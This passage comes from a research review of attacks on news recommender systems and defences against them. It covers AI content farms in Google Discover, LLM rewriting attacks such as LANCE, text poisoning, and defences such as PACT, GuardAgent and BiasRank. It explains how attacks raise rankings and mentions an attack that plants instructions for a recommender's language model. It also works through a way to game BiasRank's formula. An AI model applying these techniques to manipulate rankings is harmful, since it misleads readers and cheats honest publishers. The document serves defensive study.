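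### Machine-written stories in Google Discover

Dubious stories have reached very large audiences through Discover without any known use of the methods in these papers. In October 2025, *Google promotes fake content to millions on Discover news platform* (Waugh, 2025) reported on false British stories from sites that had appeared almost overnight. One, about new driving licence rules for people over 62, had an estimated 41 million views. The estimate comes from outside tools that track Discover. Malcolm Coles, the consultant who found the stories, called these tools imperfect because the feed is personalised. Discover works without human oversight, so there was no editor to stop the story.

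Two weeks later, *Google promises Discover ‘fix’ as more fake AI stories top rankings* (Waugh, 2025) described another false story, which promised free television licences to people over 60. The tools put its potential audience at 2.95 million. The detection company Pangram judged the text entirely machine-written. Google said it was working on a fix.

The best audience figures come from France, in *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026), by the publishers' association GESTE, the audience measurement company Médiamétrie and the technology news site Next. The study covers 232 mostly machine-written news sites that were among Discover's top 1,000 sites or recommended by MSN, Microsoft's news portal. In April 2026, these sites had 23 million visitors, almost 40% of the French population, up from 15.7 million in October 2025. More than 60% of their traffic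 came from Google and 17% from Meta.

These figures don't show that recommenders prefer machine-written text, because the 232 sites include only sites that had already succeeded. Next has identified nearly 15,000 sites of this kind, most of which presumably reach few people. The count depends on the definition. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites, lists more than 3,000 "AI content farms".

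The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach, who compiled Next's list, explained to Waugh how the operators work. Most buy expired domain names that Google News or Discover used to index, so that their sites inherit some of the old sites' standing. They look for trending subjects on social networks, generate several articles on each with large pictures and clickbait headlines, and hope that one becomes popular. Some also post the links in Facebook groups or pay for fake clicks, because they believe that Discover promotes what people click.

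This mass production differs from a rewriting attack in what the operator needs to know. LANCE uses ranks to learn which wording works, then tries to raise each chosen story. A content farm can publish a thousand stories without knowing why any of them succeeds, since one hit can pay for the rest. The average rank hardly matters to such an operator. Rewriting that makes ranks more variable could be profitable even if it lowers most stories, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that plain prompting does this. Attack studies present text as a way to avoid fake users, but these operators also use fake clicks, so they evidently don't think text is enough.

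Some content farms do rewrite articles with an algorithm in mind. Manach told The Media Online (2026) that many of the articles he found were translations, or machine paraphrases of real journalists' work that were meant to avoid accusations of "duplicate content". PYMNTS's *AI Fake News Found Its Perfect Home in Google Discover* describes a fraud operation called Pushpaganda, which used machine-written content to get into Discover and then tricked readers into accepting browser notifications that delivered scareware.

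None of these reports documents anyone optimising a story's text against a news recommender. The closest thing is a tool advertised by Dayez in *DiscoForge*. It predicts how often people will click a title and image in Discover, so that publishers can improve them before publication. The tool would serve as a crude surrogate for the feed, but there is no evidence that its predictions are accurate or that anyone has used it in an attack.

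Real cases might also be hard to recognise. A publisher that tested headlines as Upworthy did, but with traffic from a personalised feed, would be optimising for readers and the recommender at once. The resulting headlines would look like any others, and an outsider would need the discarded versions and the publisher's traffic data to tell them apart.

### Do readers notice a rewritten story?

If readers distrusted rewritten news, they might ignore or report it, and a higher rank would help an attacker less. In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested how 225 Americans respond to rewritten news. They had GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 rewrite a real article about emergency managers who no longer count on federal help after disasters. Four groups of 45 read versions with neutral or extreme sentiment, each either balanced or one-sided, and a fifth group of 45 read the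 original. Nobody knew at first that a language model had changed the text.

The rewriting had little effect on how trustworthy or biased people found the article. On a scale from 1 to 7, the original scored 5.38 for trustworthiness and the four rewritten versions scored between 5.20 and 5.44. For perceived bias, the original scored 5.00 and the rewritten versions between 4.80 and 5.36. None of these differences was statistically significant. The emotional ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, changed more. With extreme sentiment, disgust rose from 2.62 to as much as 3.36, anxiety from 2.84 to 3.53 and anger from 2.93 to 3.51.

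So a version written to upset people could do so without seeming less trustworthy, which would help an attacker, but the evidence is weak. The study used one article, and with 45 people per group it could reliably detect only medium-sized effects. Participants also rated every version, including the original, as fairly trustworthy, fairly biased and fairly unbalanced. Some may have favoured the upper end of every scale, which would hide real differences.

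After learning about the language model and reading the original, participants rated trustworthiness about a quarter of a point lower on average. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that disclosure modestly improved trust. The drop is hard to interpret because participants had seen two versions by then and may have been reacting to the comparison.

Readers of a news site would normally see only the altered version of an article, so they could miss problems that a comparison with the original would reveal. Before the experiment, three political scientists compared rewrites of three candidate articles with the originals. One set of rewrites had dropped an attacker's nationality, and a reviewer pointed out that this hid that he came from a country not covered by a travel ban. Khatiwada and colleagues rejected that article for the experiment.

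Participants in the experiment were paid to read full articles, so it can't show whether people would click on a rewritten headline or stay on the page. The French data give a rough idea of whether they would stay. Visitors to the machine-written sites spent less time on each page than visitors to traditional media and viewed only a third as many pages. Some Discover readers do object, and Google's slides in Zurich included complaints about machine-made content in German, Italian and French. A service that measures reading time or complaints could use them to demote such stories. NAML, NRMS and LSTUR count every click equally, even when the reader closes the story after two seconds.

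## Can a platform detect rewritten stories or train its recommender to ignore the wording?

A platform can try to catch rewritten stories before it ranks them, or it can train its recommender to respond less to changes of wording. Researchers have run only small tests of detection. Only one detailed study, PACT, has tested the training approach on news. Its defence weakened every attack in its tests but did not stop the strongest one.

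### Spotting machine wording

Zhao and colleagues trained a small three-layer network to distinguish LANCE's rewrites from the original texts, using the probability GPT-2 assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word). They trained it on 70% of the texts and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy was above 70% on the rewrites made for NAML but lower on those for NRMS and LSTUR, probably because a headline alone has few tokens. Networks trained on ATR-2FT's rewrites were more accurate for all three recommenders, so LANCE's rewrites are harder to detect.

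An accuracy of 70% is too low to be useful when attacks are rare. Suppose 300 of 42,000 articles are attacks and the detector correctly classifies 70% of both the attacks and the genuine articles. It would flag 210 attacks and about 12,500 genuine articles, so only about one in 60 flagged articles would be an attack.

Another problem is that the network may have learned only to recognise machine-written text, since every rewrite in the test was an attack and every honest text was an original. It would probably flag Llama's plain rewrites too, because their perplexity on NAML is similar, although most of them didn't raise a story's rank. Such a network would flag honest stories that a newsroom had tidied with a language model, but miss headlines that a human editor had tested on a surrogate recommender. The paper doesn't report running the detector on Llama's plain rewrites, which would have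 shown how serious this confusion is.

*GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger detectors on product and business listings. Most of the attacks, such as TextFooler's word swaps, typos and rewriting by ChatGPT, were ones Zhang, Liu and colleagues had used on product titles. GuardAgent gives a language model pairs of texts, one original and one altered, and the model guesses which is the attack. After every three mistakes, a language model compares them and revises a list of written rules, for example about odd punctuation or exaggerated claims. GuardAgent then judges new texts using these rules and the three most similar examples it has stored. The table shows the share of attacks caught, then the share of honest texts wrongly flagged.

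| | Amazon musical instruments | Yelp businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity threshold | 2% / 1% | 1% / 1% |
| Language model, instructions only | 32% / 2% | 17% / 0% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on labelled examples | 60% / 8% | 64% / 4% |
| GuardAgent | 88% / 3% | 68% / 1% |

The perplexity detector flags unusually surprising text, so it is poorly suited to detecting LANCE's rewrites, which are less surprising than ordinary news. GuardAgent had the most trouble with word swaps, especially on Yelp, where business names vary so much that a substituted word may not look odd. It caught every case of DrunkAgent, an attack it wasn't trained on, but DrunkAgent's texts contain rows of exclamation marks and explicit instructions to the recommender's language model.

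Yang and colleagues did not test GuardAgent on news. Exaggerated wording is a sign of a doctored product title but is normal in a tabloid, and a sober rewrite by LANCE would break few of GuardAgent's rules. Even if GuardAgent's Amazon rates held for news, about five out of six flagged stories would be honest in a catalogue with 300 attacks among 42,000 articles. The honest texts in their Amazon test were again all originals, with no innocent machine rewrites.

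The platform needs to know whether the wording raised the story's rank, regardless of who wrote it. It could measure this by paraphrasing the headline and scoring both versions. PACT includes a similar comparison in training.

### How PACT trains a recommender

PACT (Pooled Attack Consistency Training) teaches a recommender to give a story the same score for the same reader however the headline is phrased. Chen and colleagues first collect a pool of rewrites for each training article from 16 sources:

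- Eight use the language model Qwen3.6-27B, which imitates four publishers (CNN, The New York Times, the National Enquirer and The Sun) and writes in four tones, from objective to sensational.
- Four use another model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, to write positive, negative, neutral and suspenseful versions.
- Four are real attacks, namely LANCE and ATR-2FT, each trained once with Mistral Small 3.2 and once with Olmo 3.

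Chen and colleagues call these rewrites fact-checked, but they only compared each one with the original headline and removed those that changed the people, events, quantities, dates or attribution. This check can't establish whether the story is true. They don't explain how they carried it out, and they mention no human reviewers.

PACT then takes a recommender that has finished its ordinary training and trains it for two more passes through the data. Whenever an article with a pool comes up as a candidate for reader u, the program draws one of its rewrites, j, at random and computes the penalty

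d(j) = ( (s(u, rewrite j) − s(u, original)) / τ )².

Here s is the recommender's score, and τ is the typical spread of scores within one list before the defence. A penalty of 1 means that the new wording moved the score by one such spread. The full loss is

L = L(click) + 0.3 × (½ D⁺ + ½ D⁻).

L(click) is the ordinary click loss, calculated on the original headlines. D⁺ is the average penalty for articles that readers clicked, and D⁻ is the average for those they passed over. There are up to four passed-over articles for every click, so a single average would mostly reflect those.

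In the toy case with two readers, the rewrite changed the article's score by +0.10 with reader A and −0.05 with reader B. If τ is 0.1, the penalties are 1 for A and 0.25 for B. Gains and losses both add to the penalty, so they can't cancel out across readers. Training can reduce the penalty by making a rewrite move the article's vector less. It can also turn the readers' vectors until they are at right angles to that movement, in which case the wording still affects the article's vector but not its ranking.

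### Why one rewrite per visit is enough

Scoring every rewrite in a pool of M would multiply the extra work by M. PACT scores one, and each has a probability of 1/M of being the one. The expected penalty is therefore

E[d] = (1/M) · d(1) + (1/M) · d(2) + … + (1/M) · d(M),

which is the average over the whole pool. If four rewrites have penalties of 0, 0.04, 0.16 and 1, the average is 0.30. No single draw gives 0.30, but many draws from the same state of the model average out to it. The gradient, which determines each training step, behaves the same way, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients and the probabilities don't depend on the model's parameters. Adding more sources to the pool thus makes training no slower, although someone still has to generate the rewrites beforehand.

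The average may be the wrong target. An attacker choosing among those four rewrites would use the last, whose penalty is more than three times the average. Training on the highest-penalty rewrite in each pool would better prepare the recommender for an attacker who tries many headlines and publishes the most effective one, but it would require scoring every rewrite. Chen and colleagues mention AdStyle, a fake-news detection method that comes closer to this by selecting prompts partly for how much they confuse the detector, but they don't test anything similar on recommenders.

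### Results against LANCE

Chen and colleagues compare PACT with two older defences. One is Source Bias, their name for the remedy Zhou and colleagues proposed for recommenders that favour machine-written text. Like PACT, it penalises differences in score between an original and its rewrite, but all its rewrites come from a single model, here Mistral. During training, it also replaces about half of the eligible articles in readers' histories with rewrites.

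The other is adapted from SheepDog, a method that makes fake-news detectors less sensitive to style. Mistral rewrites the candidates in a list, once in a sober style and once in an emotional or sensational one, and the loss penalises any change in the click probabilities across the list. But if rewriting adds 0.3 to every score in the list, the probabilities stay the same and the penalty is zero. An attacker rewrites only a few articles in a catalogue, so those would gain 0.3 over all the others, a gain that PACT's penalty would register.

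All three defences started from the same trained recommenders and had the same number of training steps. The attacks used Gemma 4 to write the final headlines, and none of the defences had trained on text from any Gemma model. The table shows LANCE's boost success rate (BSR), then the average number of places gained.

| | NAML | NRMS | LSTUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.571 / 1,444 | 0.614 / 2,275 | 0.566 / 959 |
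| SheepDog-adapted | 0.552 / 713 | 0.584 / 1,693 | 0.549 / 534 |
| Source Bias | 0.548 / 632 | 0.587 / 1,758 | 0.551 / 565 |
| PACT | 0.526 / 205 | 0.554 / 1,271 | 0.533 / 50 |

PACT reduced BSR by 4.5 percentage points on NAML, 6.0 on NRMS and 3.3 on LSTUR. These reductions were 2.2, 3.0 and 1.6 points larger than the better of the other two defences achieved. On NRMS, LANCE still succeeds in 55% of cases.

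BSR understates the defence's effect because it counts a rise of one place the same as a rise of 10,000. Measured by average places gained, PACT removed 86% of LANCE's effect on NAML and 95% on LSTUR, but only 44% on NRMS. The paper doesn't explain why NRMS is so much harder to protect. The number of targets in the average reader's top 50 also fell by 20% to 29%. The paper doesn't report the counts without an attack for the defended recommenders either, so it is unclear how much of this fall is due to the attack failing.

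PACT's lead over the other defences in BSR and top-50 counts is statistically significant across the five training runs. This doesn't show that the lead would hold for a different set of stories, and the only evidence so far comes from MIND-small.

Nobody checked the meaning of the attackers' headlines, so some of LANCE's remaining gain may again come from headlines that overstate their story. PACT is not trained directly against such headlines, because its pool contains only rewrites that passed the comparison with the original.

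### Rewrites that lose places

A recommender that truly ignored wording would leave a rewritten story exactly where the original was. PACT overshoots. Using the average ranks that Chen and colleagues report, one can work out what it does to headlines that Gemma 4 31B rewrote with only a prompt:

| Average places gained by prompted rewrites | NAML | NRMS | LSTUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | −98 | 196 | −384 |
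| PACT | −310 | 91 | −565 |

On NAML and LSTUR, these rewrites were already falling in the ranking, and PACT lowered them by about 200 more places. The other two defences had a smaller effect in the same direction. Chen and colleagues treat every lower figure as an improvement, which makes sense if every rewriter is an attacker. But the drop also slightly penalises newsrooms that use a language model honestly for their machine wording, much as a detector would. Two hundred places in a list of 42,416 may not matter in practice, but a platform that adopts PACT should check that the penalty doesn't grow as more machine-written text enters the pool.

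### The pool matters more than the loss

PACT trains on real attacks and Source Bias only on prompted rewrites, so the two differ in training texts as well as loss, and comparing them doesn't separate the effects of each. Chen and colleagues also trained PACT on smaller pools, one of which uses the same Mistral prompt as Source Bias. The table gives BSR averaged over the three attacks (prompting, ATR-2FT and LANCE).

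| | NAML | NRMS | LSTUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.544 | 0.562 | 0.530 |
| Source Bias | 0.528 | 0.543 | 0.518 |
| PACT, one Mistral prompt | 0.528 | 0.543 | 0.517 |
| PACT, 12 prompted sources | 0.522 | 0.535 | 0.510 |
| PACT, four trained attacks | 0.520 | 0.532 | 0.508 |
| PACT, all 16 sources | 0.516 | 0.528 | 0.505 |

With the same kind of rewrites, PACT and Source Bias perform almost equally well, so PACT's advantage comes almost entirely from its pool of rewrites. PACT also did better with the four trained attacks than with the twelve prompted sources, even though every version used the same number of rewrites per article. Training on real attacks seems to help more than training on a wide range of styles. A larger pool isn't always better, since on NRMS targets gained 754 places on average with the full pool and only 678 with the four attacks alone.

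Chen and colleagues tested whether the defence also works on attacks outside its pool. They removed both LANCE sources from the pool and tested the recommender on LANCE, then did the same with ATR-2FT. Targets gained between 77 and 94 more places than with the full pool, and BSR rose by about half a point. On NRMS, for instance, LANCE's gain rose from 1,271 places to 1,354, still well below the 1,693 with the best of the other defences.

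PACT can thus protect against a strategy missing from its pool, but LANCE wasn't entirely new to the defended recommender. The remaining sources included positive, negative and neutral rewrites, the same three sentiments LANCE's explorer uses, and a range of tones that overlap with its styles. An attack that works on a different principle, such as TextFooler's search for the best word swap, would be a harder test.

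### What if the attacker trains against the defence?

An attacker might obtain ranks from the defended recommender and train on them, so Chen and colleagues retrained LANCE and ATR-2FT separately against each defended system. Retraining hardly helped LANCE against PACT. The version trained on undefended recommenders gained 205 places on NAML, 1,271 on NRMS and 50 on LSTUR, while the retrained version gained 213, 1,249 and 47. Against the other two defences, retraining added between 24 and 53 places.

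PACT may have removed most of the weaknesses that LANCE can learn to exploit, or the attack may be too weak, since an attacker who has studied a defence should normally do better than one who hasn't. PACT clearly left some weaknesses on NRMS, where even the old version of LANCE gained over 1,200 places. LANCE learns from rewrites that enter a reader's top 50, and a defended recommender may give it fewer of these. The experiments don't show how well PACT would withstand an attacker who uses the ranks to pick the best of many rewrites.

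### Do readers lose the style they like?

Some readers prefer dry headlines and others breathless ones, and a recommender that ignores wording can't account for this. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite work on recommenders that match readers with writing styles as well as events. They respond that PACT keeps the click loss, so the recommender still learns what each reader opens.

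That answer is only partly convincing, because the two terms of the loss conflict when a reader clicks on a story for its style. Suppose someone opens a crime story because its headline is lurid. The click loss raises the score of the lurid version, and the penalty pushes a sober version toward the same score. The easiest way for the recommender to reduce both terms is to learn that this reader likes crime stories. If the reader would have skipped the sober version, that inference is wrong, and the click data can't correct it because they never include the same story under two headlines.

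How much this matters depends on how much accuracy the recommender loses. Chen and colleagues compared recommenders with and without PACT on the same test visits, using LANCE's headlines in both cases. With PACT, nDCG@5 fell by 0.49% on NAML and 1.26% on NRMS but rose by 0.74% on LSTUR, and the other accuracy measures changed less. If style strongly influenced clicks in MIND and PACT had erased it, accuracy should have fallen further.

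But these are averages over all readers, so a minority with strong tastes could get much worse recommendations without changing the averages much. The paper doesn't break the results down by reader. PACT also hasn't made the recommender ignore style completely, given how far LANCE still moves stories on NRMS, and a stricter defence could harm recommendations more. The gain on LSTUR is hard to interpret because the defended recommender had two extra passes of training. A version with the same extra training but no penalty would show whether PACT caused the gain.

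The small loss on NRMS is still about 40 times larger than the 0.03% drop in nDCG@5 that LANCE caused when Zhao and colleagues attacked their own version of NRMS. A platform that cares only about predicting clicks would be better off tolerating the attack. The case for PACT rests on fairness to other publishers and on readers' trust, neither of which nDCG measures. Arguably, a news service should also give less weight to lurid wording, whether or not it attracts clicks. That is an editorial decision, and a platform that uses PACT's penalty applies it to all readers.

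### Using the rest of the article

A recommender should be able to detect an exaggerated headline by comparing it with the story. Chen and colleagues cite a method by Shu and colleagues that uses contrastive learning to relate titles to abstracts and reduce the influence of misleading titles. Contrastive learning typically moves the vectors of matching texts closer together and those of mismatched texts further apart. The method should help less against a rewritten headline that stays faithful to the story, because it would still match the abstract. An attacker who can edit both the headline and the abstract, as LANCE does against NAML, could also exaggerate both. Nobody appears to have tested the method against a rewriting attack.

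Fact-checking would address false stories, which PACT does not. PACT makes a recommender less sensitive to rewording that keeps the facts the same, which gives an attacker more reason to change the facts. A recommender with access to a truthfulness score could demote invented stories, but it would not demote accurate rewrites. The original SheepDog includes a component trained to predict from a story's content whether it is true. Chen and colleagues left this component out of their adaptation, and MIND has no true-or-false labels to train it on.

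The closest working system demotes biased articles instead of false ones. *Bias-Mitigating News Search with BiasRank* describes a method for search engines that its authors say would also work for recommendation. It scores an article d for a query as

(1 − λ) × relevance(d) + λ × (1 − bias(d)),

where λ sets how much bias counts. A language model marks each biased sentence and rates its intensity from 0 to 1. The article's bias is the average of two numbers, the share of its sentences that are biased and the mean intensity of those sentences.

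To test BiasRank, Menzner and Leidner added 85 slanted Fox News articles to a large Reuters archive and ran 40 neutral queries. With λ at 0.5 and a standard search method, the measured bias of the top ten results fell by 66% and their relevance by 13%. In their abstract, they call the loss of relevance negligible, which fits the milder settings better. The 66% figure also comes from the same model that BiasRank used to demote articles. Measured by how many of the planted articles remained, bias fell by 41%.

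An attacker could exploit the formula. A 20-sentence article with four biased sentences of intensity 0.6 has a bias score of (0.20 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.40. If the attacker makes two neutral sentences slightly biased, with an intensity of 0.1, the share of biased sentences rises to 0.30 but their mean intensity falls to 0.43. The bias score drops to about 0.37, so the article ranks higher even though it contains more slant.

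Even with a better formula, BiasRank would stop few of the attacks on news recommenders. It scores the whole article for bias, so a new headline barely changes the result, and LANCE's neutral rewrites would contain nothing for it to penalise. The BiasRank paper suggests adding fact-checking in future, so that accuracy counts alongside tone.

### Which defences would stop poisoning?

None of these methods addresses TDP-CP, which swaps words in articles people have already read. PACT relies on a recommender that has learned from clean data, and its click loss treats the stored headlines as correct. If an attacker has changed "lake" to "glacier" in one of them, the recommender learns the false association, and the consistency penalty may spread it to every paraphrase of the altered headline. A detector of machine-written text isn't much use either, because the rest of the headline is still the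 human original. A check for odd wording might work better on news headlines than the perplexity threshold did on product titles, which are often strings of keywords, but this is untested.

The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) divides defences against poisoning into those that filter the data before training and those that make training robust to the poisoned data that remains. In *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense*, Xu, Wu and Lian (2023) warn that adversarial training is designed mostly for attacks on already trained models and protects only weakly against poisoning. Their method fine-tunes the recommender on similar training examples just before each recommendation. If the attacker has altered those examples, the fine-tuning could worsen the attack's effect.

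*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that a recommender built with its method will still show a user at least r of the N items it would have shown without an attack, where r depends on the number of fake users. The proof covers attacks meant to ruin recommendations in general and doesn't cover TDP-CP, which promotes one story and uses no fake users. A single edit changes the training data of every genuine reader who clicked the article, so a limit on fake accounts doesn't limit the damage.

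*Robust Defense Mechanisms for Agentic News Recommenders* (Myakala and Bura, 2025) appears to describe the only defence aimed specifically at poisoned news recommenders. According to its abstract, the defence combines robust learning, data cleaning and anomaly detection, and it raised nDCG@10 by 10.6% under attack on a widely used news dataset. The abstract doesn't specify whether the attack altered clicks or text, or what the 10.6% is measured against. Better overall accuracy also wouldn't show that the defence stops a targeted attack, which can promote one story while leaving nDCG almost unchanged.

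A platform can counter edits to old articles without a new model by training only on the version of each headline that readers saw when they clicked. An attacker could still choose the wording before publication, but any clicks would then be readers' real responses to that wording.
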